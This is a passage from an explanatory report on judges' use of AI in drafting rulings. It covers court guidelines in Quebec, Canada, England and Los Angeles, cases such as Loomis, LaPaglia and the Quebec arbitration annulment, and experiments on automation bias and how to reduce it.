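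In Frankfurt, Ortega's lawyer would argue that the draft was the real decision, as the score was in *SCHUFA*, because judges sign 96 of every 100 drafts. This argument would hardly depend on what her own judge did in those three minutes. It would apply equally to a conscientious judge who spent half an hour on the file, if the court nearly always followed the program. The court would reply that judges sign the drafts because the drafts are correct. The best way to find out who was right would be an experiment that hid some of the drafts from judges. The lawyer would have a weaker case under Article 92 alone, because a judge with full authority read the draft and signed it.

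The judge's own conduct matters more in London. A three-minute review might be meaningful if she knew what to look for and had the statement on her screen, but not if she only checked the spelling of the names. The Act sets no minimum time, and a minimum would be a poor test because a judge can leave a file open without reading it.

In Sydney the ruling would almost certainly stand as a decision, because the judge reached a conclusion and signed it. Ortega could argue on appeal that the decision was wrong, but not that there was no decision. In Bogotá it would count against the judge that the program had assessed the evidence, applied the time limit and proposed the result before she had thought about any of them. The judge in T-323 had done all three himself.

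The consequences also differ by jurisdiction. If Ortega's ruling counts as the program's, it is unlawful in the EU unless legislation authorises it. In Britain, she gets information and a chance to have a person review it. In Colombia, the ruling would probably violate her right to due process and could be invalid. Under the *Pintarich* majority, a ruling that nobody had thought about might not count as a ruling at all. Ortega would then owe nothing under it, but the same rule cost Pintarich about A$318,000.

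The right-hand column, where the judge decides before AI drafts the ruling, looks safe under every test, and Rodriguez, the judge in Texas, works this way. But suppose the judge in Ortega's case carefully considers a summary that omits the January payment, concludes that Harrow filed in time, and asks the program to write that up. She has gone through a mental process, her involvement is meaningful by most standards, and she reached her conclusion before any draft existed. Only *SCHUFA* might offer Ortega an argument, if her lawyer could show that the summary played the determining role, and he would first have to know that a program wrote it.

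## What do courts allow judges to hand over?

The legal tests for a human decision apply once a ruling exists. Courts have also begun writing rules about what their judges may give to a program before then. Under all of these rules, the judge must make the decision and remains responsible for it. The rules differ on preparatory work, such as summarising a file or picking out dates, where a mistake can be enough to make Ortega lose.

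### Quebec draws the line by task

On 31 August 2026 the chief justices of Quebec's four court systems signed common guidelines on generative AI (programs that produce new content, such as language models). Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* says judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing or characterising facts, weighing evidence, deciding the outcome or drafting any of the analysis in their reasons. Under strict conditions, they may consider using it for administrative work, a chronology of facts they have already selected, a purely descriptive summary or finding information in a document they supply.

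Under the guidelines, judges may also have generative AI correct or translate text they have written themselves, such as a speech, but not a draft judgment. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* mentions this permission but leaves out the exception. The courts call the guidelines recommendations, although they worded some passages as prohibitions.

The line is hardest to apply to summaries. The chief justices distinguish between descriptive selection, which reports who said or wrote what and in what order, and normative selection, which settles what is relevant, decisive or credible. A program may help only with descriptive selection. A judge with Harrow's file could ask for every entry on Ortega's card statement in date order, including the January payment and the March credit. She could not ask for the date of the last payment, because the answer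 depends on whether the March credit, a reversed late fee, counts as a payment.

That improves on the Colombian court's distinction between descriptive questions and questions about how to resolve a case, because it catches the question that Ortega's case depends on. But every summary leaves things out, which requires some view of what matters. Taken strictly, the guidelines allow complete lists and rule out most of what people usually call a summary.

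The confidentiality rules may restrict judges even more. Judges should not give a program confidential or identifying information, and no Quebec court has its own approved tool yet. Someone would have to remove Ortega's name, address and account number before giving her statement to a program. According to a self-assessment form attached to the guidelines, the protected categories cover almost all material connected with a judge's deliberations.

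The same form deals with anchoring. The judge asks herself whether she worked out her own analysis before consulting the program, whether she avoided using its text as the starting point for her reasons, and whether she kept a record of her earlier thinking. Such a record would help to show whether she decided before consulting the program, which was hard to prove in the Colombian case. The form is optional and has no legal force.

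In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, criticised the guidelines for listing prohibitions without teaching judges to use the technology properly. He agrees with their substance but, according to Vernier (2026), in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*, he also thinks confining AI to repeating what people said wastes its ability to spot inconsistencies. He would have preferred compulsory training before judges use the tools. He is right about inconsistencies in a case like Ortega's, where a program that compared the complaint with the card statement might have flagged the March "payment" for the judge.

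A month later, the Canadian Judicial Council took a position closer to his. Its new guidelines cover federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the council sorts uses of AI into permitted, restricted and prohibited. Spotting inconsistencies in evidence and translating draft reasons are restricted uses, which a judge may make if she verifies the results independently. The council's guidelines therefore allow a Superior Court judge in Montreal to have a program translate her draft, while the other set advises against it. The conflict is probably theoretical for now, because the council also prohibits putting court documents into tools that the court does not control, and her court has no tool of its own.

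### England and Wales draw it by role

In England and Wales, the main limit is that AI may support judges' decision-making but not replace it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary made this commitment in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, adds that the tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

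The guidance that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued in October 2025 lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI. It does not recommend AI for legal research that produces information a judge cannot verify. It also does not recommend AI for legal analysis, because current public chatbots do not analyse or reason convincingly. This objection to legal analysis would no longer apply if chatbots became good enough at it. Better software would not affect the line drawn by the Quebec chief justices, because they base it on the belief that judging is an exclusively human act.

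A limit based on role does not settle what to do about a summary of Harrow's file. Most people would call a summary support, yet one that omits the January payment could determine the outcome. The English guidance addresses this by separately requiring judges to always read the underlying documents. A judge who did so would have a good chance of finding the January payment even if the summary omitted it, but she would lose much of the time saving that is the main reason to want a summary. The Quebec chief justices likewise warn that checking can cancel out an apparent gain in efficiency. Los Angeles staff attorneys have about four minutes for each default judgment file, so they could hardly meet the English standard with or without AI.

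In 2023, Birss became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a ruling. He explained that he had been about to do the task himself, knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That reasoning is sensible for a paragraph about familiar law, but it would not help with a file a judge has not read, because she could not tell whether something was missing.

The position statement also limits judges to approved tools, which must keep their data in the United Kingdom and have no access to the web, according to Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The judiciary has run pilots on summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, among other tasks, partly to find out how much human checking the outputs need.

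Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to test more ambitious uses of AI in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The AI would analyse case material and do legal research for judges. This need not conflict with the guidance, since the doubts it raises about research concern answers that a judge cannot verify. But whoever chooses which material to analyse in a criminal case has considerable influence over the case, and the word "support" is broad enough to include making that choice.

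### American courts mostly decide for themselves

California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, requires a court to have a policy before it uses generative AI, but leaves much of the policy's content to each court. CalMatters reports that most of the state's trial courts now have one. In the federal courts, rules can differ from one judge to the next. After the mistaken order, Neals banned generative AI for legal research and drafting in his chambers. Another federal judge, Dominguez Braswell, wrote a policy for her own staff and, in *Judges On AI*, describes AI as integral to her work. So whether AI is used to read a party's papers may depend on which judge gets the case.

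The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) suggests using risk to decide which tasks judges can hand over. Research on a reliable platform and summaries of legal information for internal drafting count as moderate risk, because a careful person can typically find and fix the errors. Applying the law in a way that could affect someone's rights or the outcome counts as high risk and requires expert legal judgement. The approach is flexible, since the same program could be moderate-risk when it finds the statute on debt buyers and high-risk when it marks Harrow's time limit as met. Its weak point is the assumption that people will find the errors in moderate-risk work, since in a default case the person with the most reason to look for them has not responded.

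The best figures on what judges do with this freedom come from the Northwestern University survey, in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used AI in their work. Daniel Wu reported in the Washington Post article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that the 60% counts every judge who had used one of a set of popular AI tools at least once. Only about 22% used AI daily or weekly, so the larger figure may include judges who tried a chatbot once and gave it up. Even if the 112 judges were a random sample, the 22% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Judges interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who has AI draft some of his rulings, co-authored the survey.

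Rodriguez uses AI well before he starts drafting. He has it build a timeline from the filings, and he may ask it for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In an age discrimination case, he said he would upload all the evidence submitted with a request to decide the case before trial, then ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. In Quebec, that would count as normative selection, which is not allowed. The practice matters less if he also reads the evidence himself, because the program can then only add statements he might have missed. If he reads only what it found, its output determines which evidence he considers.

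Rodriguez and two state judges, Samantha Jessner of Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson of Florida, said that they use AI to help draft a ruling only after deciding the case. This order looks safest under the legal tests, but AI may already have influenced the decision by then. Patterson, for example, said that his court's tool reports whether the law supports what the parties have filed, and a judge could read that report before making up her mind.

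Specialised legal tools usually link to the cases they cite, which makes checking easier. In 2024 a Stanford study found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made fewer mistakes than general chatbots but still made them in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since. Judge Goddard uses AI to check her own orders for invented cases before she sends them out, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. This should catch errors like those that have embarrassed other judges.

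### The Learned Hand pilots

The company Learned Hand sells courts a program that it presents as an AI clerk, built on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded the company in 2024. Its product is separate from the default judgment assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested, although the Los Angeles court has received both.

About half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles got access to an AI program in early 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. It summarises motions, which are the parties' requests to the court, and uses samples of the judge's own writing to draft tentative rulings, which the parties can still argue against. The contract costs roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Riverside County has a $10,000 test agreement, and staff attorneys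 there mainly use the program for research memos. Michigan's Supreme Court has used it since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, in both criminal and civil cases. If that court refuses an application without detailed reasons, the applicant will have little text to check for mistakes.

The Los Angeles pilot's effect on real cases is unclear. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must "review and edit the draft before adopting tentative rulings", which suggests that some drafts become rulings. But a court spokesperson told CalMatters that judges test the program on motions they have already decided, and that the court is months or years away from introducing such a tool. The contract does allow tests on live cases. The editing requirement may have been written for when the tool is introduced, but it is weak because a judge could meet it by changing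 two words.

Nathan Hochman, the county's chief prosecutor, objected that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a law clerk wrote it. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot made the same point anonymously. The court replied that research attorneys and clerks have long helped with analysis and drafting without taking over judges' role in the decision. This doesn't answer Hochman, who had already said that a clerk's draft has the same effect. Klapper responded on accuracy, saying that the program checks each sentence of a draft against its sources and that judges can follow links to verify it. If the check works, it should prevent invented authorities, but a draft can still anchor the judge when all its citations are genuine.

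Critics worry more about criminal cases. The contract permits the program to work on requests to exclude evidence and requests from convicted people to reopen their cases, though the court has not used it for either. CalMatters also reports that two judges who lead the criminal branch told colleagues the program could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences on the grounds of racial bias. According to a judge who was there, it would draft tentative decisions on whether petitions should go forward. Klapper and the court's chief executive, David Slayton, denied any such plan. The court later confirmed that the contract allows this use but said no such work had begun.

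Klapper argues that people can test a machine for bias more easily than they can test a judge, though he does not claim that the program is free of bias. The name-swapping test of the default judgment assistant supports his argument. But such tests only help if other people can see the results, and Learned Hand had published none when CalMatters reported on the pilot. Patterson, whose Florida court is running its own tests of AI tools, called the preliminary results "very positive" without giving figures. Courts considering such a purchase so far have very little evidence from these pilots.

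### What the parties learn

In most of these courts, a party would probably never find out that a program had worked on her case.

| Court or body | Uses it allows | Uses it rules out or advises against | What judges must tell the parties | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's courts | Administrative work, descriptive summaries, chronologies of facts the judge has picked out | Legal reasoning, characterising facts, weighing evidence, drafting reasons | Nothing | Independent check of all output against the source |
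| Canadian Judicial Council | Summaries, organising documents, improving the judge's text; with more care, spotting inconsistencies in evidence | Deciding questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, deciding guilt or sentence | Generally nothing about their own use | Check summaries; verify riskier uses independently |
| England and Wales | Summaries and administrative work, with approved tools | Determining the outcome or displacing the judge's reasoning | Generally nothing about preparatory work | Approve every output and read the underlying documents |
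| Los Angeles pilot | Summaries, research, draft rulings in civil cases | Adopting a draft without reviewing and editing it | That they used AI, if it wrote the whole document | Review and edit every draft |

Los Angeles judges who follow their court's rules may never have to disclose that they used generative AI. State rules require judges to consider disclosing it, but not to disclose it. Court policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document. Los Angeles also requires judges to edit every draft ruling, and an edited draft is arguably no longer written entirely by AI. When CalMatters asked whether plaintiffs knew that the courts were testing the program on their cases, both courts refused to say.

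The usual argument for letting judges use AI without disclosing it is that they have never had to describe how they prepared a ruling, including which parts a clerk wrote. A practical objection to disclosure is that if nearly every judge uses a search engine with some AI in it, the parties would learn nothing from a standard notice at the foot of every ruling. But without disclosure, the parties have more work to do. Lee points out that lawyers in Quebec must now check the citations in rulings themselves, because nobody will tell them which rulings need checking.

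The Canadian Judicial Council expects courts to be open about the AI systems they deploy but does not require individual judges to disclose their own use. Ortega would then know that her court uses a program to summarise debt files. She would not know what the summary of her own file contained, but her lawyer would know to ask.

Witnesses in England may soon face a much stricter rule than judges. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, influence can include affecting what goes into a statement. A witness who let AI choose which events to mention could not honestly sign that declaration, but the judge could read an AI summary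 of the same statement without disclosing it. The council did not consider this difference because judges' own use of AI was outside its remit, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes. A witness's own memory is the evidence, while a judge can check a summary against the documents. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but only if the judge does check.

A South African judge chose to disclose using ChatGPT in a case much like Ortega's. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, Masina had fallen behind on his car loan and argued that the bank had not credited some of his payments. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) recounts that the judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile his payments with the bank's ledger, checked the result, found that the bank had credited them and ordered him to return the car. The ruling states that the reconciliation came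 from ChatGPT, although South Africa's judiciary has not finished its AI policy and so had none requiring disclosure. Because the judge disclosed it, Masina can have someone check the reconciliation line by line. Under Quebec's guidelines, the judge should not have asked ChatGPT to analyse the payments, but a judge there who did so anyway would have no duty to tell him.

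## Who answers for a shared decision, and how can it be challenged?

Suppose Ortega's judge, unlike Masina's, does not disclose that she used a program, and Ortega first hears of the ruling when Harrow starts taking money from her wages. Ortega gets a copy of her file, finds the January payment and works out that Harrow sued 29 days too late. She wants to know who is responsible and what she can do.

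Everyone involved can say someone else is responsible. The judge signed the ruling but did not build the program that chose the March date. The supplier built it but decided nothing about Ortega, and tells courts in its manual to check the output. The court's managers bought the program and left staff four minutes for each file, but never saw Ortega's.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is spread out like this, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology, because people go on thinking that it works.

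One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. No control-room instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

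Aviation shows how rules can produce the same result. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even if software does most of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. Court rules on AI similarly make the judge responsible for whatever she signs, no matter how little of the file she was shown.

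But a judge has more control than those operators had. She can open the card statement, adjourn the case or refuse to use the program. She also has more protection, because judges in the United States and England are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings. A higher court can reverse her, a disciplinary body can reprimand her and a newspaper can criticise her, but Ortega can't make her pay damages. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she accepts that blame doesn't always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame for its software.

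The idea therefore fits some adjudicators much better than others. It hardly fits Jeanniot, the Quebec arbitrator whose award cited invented authorities. According to a law firm's account, Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he told a trade journal that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. He could have looked them up in minutes. The idea better fits the staff attorney who had four minutes for Ortega's 55 pages, because the court can discipline her for missing a payment without asking who set that limit.

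Blame can also shift from people to software. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) repeats a warning that companies could use robots as "liability shields", and a court could likewise blame its software, which nobody can punish. The paper argues that people must therefore take responsibility for critical legal decisions. Ortega still owes $2,350 whoever is blamed, unless she can get the ruling changed.

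### Finding out that a program was used

Her first problem is that most courts would not have to tell her about the program. If they didn't, she would have to look for traces of it in the ruling, as John LaPaglia did.

LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, a platform owned by the American company Valve. He claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had made him overpay by about $3,267. Steam's terms required arbitration for such disputes. The arbitrator combined his case with those of 22 other people and rejected all his claims in January 2025. According to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the award came 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays.

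LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly outsourced his role to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the arguments. LaPaglia's lawyers pointed to unsourced statements that nobody had made in the arbitration, such as one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had.

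Valve replied that this was the only evidence and concerned one paragraph of a 27-page award. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that AI had made up.

ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, since people also write awkward, repetitive paragraphs. The unsupported statements are more troubling, but they would be just as troubling if the arbitrator had found them on a website. LaPaglia might have done better to complain, without mentioning AI, that the arbitrator had relied on facts that neither side had a chance to answer.

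No federal judge has decided whether he was right. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 because her court had no jurisdiction. A request to cancel an award does not raise a federal question merely because the arbitration involved federal law. The other route into federal court requires more than $75,000 to be at stake, and the arbitrator had awarded nothing. Even if the judge could have considered the original claim, LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800 in damages and had not shown that his legal fees would make up the difference.

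According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. Law360's case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), lists no news after the dismissal, so the award appears to stand.

### Getting the program's logic

Someone who knows that a program was used may still be unable to find out how it works. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and his sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned this rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis knew about the scores from the start, but the company that sells COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the facts about him. He argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

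In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, holding that a judge may consider COMPAS scores within limits. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) lists these limits. The scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, nor may they be the determinative factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report that contains the scores must carry written warnings. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that one of the tool's weaknesses was that Wisconsin had not tested it on the state's own population.

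The warnings are honest but hard for a judge to use. If she doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low for a man like Loomis, she can only give it a little less weight, which may make her decision worse.

A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy a year later, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The school district used a private company's program to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and it treated a low score as a reason to end a teacher's employment. The company kept its formula secret, so nobody outside it could recalculate a score. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because a new calculation could change everyone else's. The judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but allowed the one about fair procedure to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful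 way to check their scores. He noted that the company could keep its secrets, but a public body that can't use a secret formula fairly has to stop using it.

The results probably differed because a Houston teacher could lose her job over her score, whereas Loomis's judge had given other reasons for the sentence. Loomis could also check the facts that went into his score, such as his criminal record, but this is a small difference, because knowing the inputs were correct didn't tell him whether the program weighed them sensibly.

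European law can entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that the customer could not afford it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

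An explanation of that kind would help Ortega a great deal. From the sentence "If the last payment had been in January, the time limit would not have been satisfied", she would know exactly which entry to look for. However, the right to this explanation applies to decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under *SCHUFA*, a program's draft might count even though a judge signs it. But if a European court could show that its judges properly review the drafts, Ortega would probably lose the argument that her decision was automated, and with it her right to the explanation.

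### Showing that the program mattered

Loomis's case then depended on whether the score had changed his sentence. In Wisconsin, the defendant must prove that the judge relied on something improper, according to a summary of the authorities cited in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis's judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but neither he nor Loomis could know, because even an experiment could not show whether the score changed the sentence in an individual case.

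Shirley Abrahamson, a justice of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, agreed with the result but wrote separately that sentencing judges must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This would give an appeal court more to examine, but would help less in proving what led to a sentence, because the written reasons may not reveal it. Huq reads the case as requiring a human judge in the loop. If that reading is right, the case guarantees that a judge is involved but gives defendants no practical way to show that the judge deferred to the score.

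In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court made it much easier to prove that Jeanniot had used AI. The losing parties had no direct evidence of how he wrote the award, and the health authority that had won argued that the court needed an expert before it could find that he had used AI. The judge disagreed, ruling that the challengers only had to show that he more likely than not had used it. The case numbers in the award led to unrelated rulings, and the invented sources were the only authorities that supported Jeanniot's own reasoning. The judge concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and might have reconsidered if he had looked more closely at the law.

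That last step is open to doubt. Jeanniot had rejected a claim for about C$1.2 million because the clinic had missed a contractual deadline for giving notice of the dispute. The same judge found that this result was not contrary to public policy, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar deadline. A careful arbitrator might well have decided the same way. If Jeanniot's account is true, he had reached his conclusion before the tool added anything.

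The annulment is easier to defend as protecting the parties' choice of arbitrator. They had picked Jeanniot from a list of ten and were entitled to his own decision, even if someone else's would have been identical. The judge left open the possibility of a different outcome where AI plays a smaller part. He also suggested that the outcome could differ on an ordinary appeal, where a ruling with no legal error might stand despite a faulty procedure.

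Other countries have different rules for challenging such an award. English law requires "substantial injustice", meaning that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity, as Mayer Brown explains. In France, only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, so a party could argue that AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator.

Ortega's position is almost the reverse of the clinic's. She has no invented citations to show that a program was involved, but her ruling contains a legal error that anyone can demonstrate with the card statement and a calendar.

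### Over-reliance as a ground of judicial review

English law has rules that could apply to over-reliance itself when public bodies, rather than judges, make the decision. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it reached the best result. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) identified several existing grounds of review that could apply, but wrote that no court had yet applied them to automation bias.

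A council officer deciding applications for housing support might see a program's risk rating for each one. If she follows the rating and ignores an applicant's medical letter, she may have failed to take a relevant consideration into account. If she follows every rating without thinking, she may have fettered her discretion, which means restricting her own judgement when the law requires her to decide each case. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 1970 case in which a planning minister refused permission to dig gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let the other minister decide. An officer could let a program decide in the same way. If she never looks beyond the rating, she may also breach her duty to make reasonable inquiries into the facts.

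The first and last of these grounds can be fairly easy to prove. The applicant knows that she sent a medical letter, and she can see from the decision that the officer ignored it. She doesn't have to show why, so the court doesn't need to discuss automation bias.

Fettered discretion is harder to prove because it concerns how the officer used the program, and officers rarely admit that they simply follow its ratings. An applicant would need records of how often officers depart from those ratings, but Kazim and Tomlinson warn that public bodies may not collect such records in enough detail or publish them. Even with good records, a high rate of agreement would not prove that officers deferred to the program.

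A court also can't assume that people will defer to a program just because they have one. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Some believed that a predicted performance score came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and civil servants followed it less, perhaps because of a recent scandal over an algorithm that flagged benefit claimants. But in one experiment, people were more likely to rely on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. An overall rate of agreement would not show that pattern, so an applicant might need to know which ratings officers accepted as well as how many.

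### What a successful challenge achieves

Even a party who wins may not get much. The Quebec clinic won the right to start again with a new arbitrator, who could apply the same deadline. The Houston teachers settled, and the district agreed not to end teachers' employment based on scores they could not verify. If Ortega persuades the court to set aside the judgment and shows that Harrow sued too late, she will owe nothing under it. But she has to act in time, and probably without a lawyer, because few lawyers would take a case over so small a sum.

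People can also sign away their right to challenge a decision. LaPaglia was in arbitration because of Steam's terms, though these at least promised him a neutral arbitrator and written reasons. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* describes a hypothetical state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a program decide when their benefits should stop, with no appeal. The chapter argues that courts should refuse to enforce such bargains, because a person whose benefits are at stake should be able to put her case to another person. That seems right for someone who needs the $20 and so is hardly free to refuse it, but less obviously right for two companies that want to settle a small dispute cheaply.

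Correcting one person's decision also does nothing for the others. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS accused more than 40,000 people of wrongly claiming benefits, and 93% of the charges later turned out to be wrong. Individual appeals could have exposed the fault only if someone had compared them. Likewise, if a higher court overturns the ruling in Ortega's case because her judge mistook a reversed fee for a payment, the mistake will be recorded as the judge's, and the program will go on making it in other debtors' files. The Houston case had a wider effect because the teachers challenged the district's use of the scores instead of asking a court to correct them one at a time.

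## What would make the human part real?

A successful appeal would correct Ortega's ruling but leave the program, the screen and the four minutes per file as they were. Courts could change those conditions by altering what a judge does before she sees the program's output, how she reviews it, or what the court checks later. Most of the evidence on such remedies comes from laypeople and doctors rather than judges, and nearly all the remedies take extra time.

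### Answering before seeing the output

One remedy is to make the judge record her own provisional answer before she sees the program's. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think the question through. Medicine and aviation also use them, for example as checklists, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A judge who has already written "last payment: January" has a reason to look again when the program displays "Satisfied".

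Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated program, right about 75% of the time, suggested answers. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

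| When the program was wrong | No program | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Repeated the program's mistake | | 64% | 48% |

When the program's suggestion was wrong, the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing it. Across all the questions, the steps made no difference to accuracy, because the program was usually right. The three steps worked about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a provisional answer to a 30-second wait.

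Participants found the designs with forcing steps more complex. People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the program was wrong, so a court that lets its judges choose the design they prefer may end up with a less safe one. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most on the full task. Judges may enjoy it more than most people do, but perhaps not after dozens of debt cases in one day.

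A second experiment is closer to a court's work and less encouraging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI system gave a wrong assessment that contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But the first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or modify it. Only 43% then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that had seen the assessment first.

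At first, 49 of 74 people had the right answer, but only 32 had it at the end. Few of the 150 participants adopted the AI's mistake outright. Far more, 67, settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A judge has no middle option because she has to grant or refuse Harrow's request, and the experiment doesn't show which she would do.

In an earlier pretrial experiment that Agudo and colleagues cite, however, people who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's first. A provisional answer therefore probably helps somewhat, but its more dependable benefit is the record it leaves. If the Spanish participants had recorded only their final answers, nobody would have known that many of them had started out right.

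### Showing evidence, or nothing, instead of a verdict

A program can also find the relevant passages and leave the conclusion to the judge. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong answers when explanations helped them check the evidence. Their assistant gave a verdict along with its quotations, so the Los Angeles trial didn't test how the students would have done with the quotations alone.

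Which evidence the program shows matters a great deal for Ortega. To support "Satisfied", the program would quote the March entry. A list of every payment, credit and fee on her statement, in date order, would also include January and put the March credit near the late fee it reversed. Such a list is harder to make for a question like whether Harrow has proved every owner of the debt, and the judge would lose some of the time a ready answer saves.

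A program could instead give verdicts only when its confidence is fairly high. Researchers call this selective prediction, and have often assumed that people who receive no output decide as they would have without a program. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided which treatments to give. One group saw the program's wrong predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place.

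| Decisions on which the program was wrong or silent | No program | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed that they understood the message, yet some may still have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Clinicians who had used decision tools before mostly avoided this, although they also differed from the others in age and training. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and so could withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a program in actual use has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

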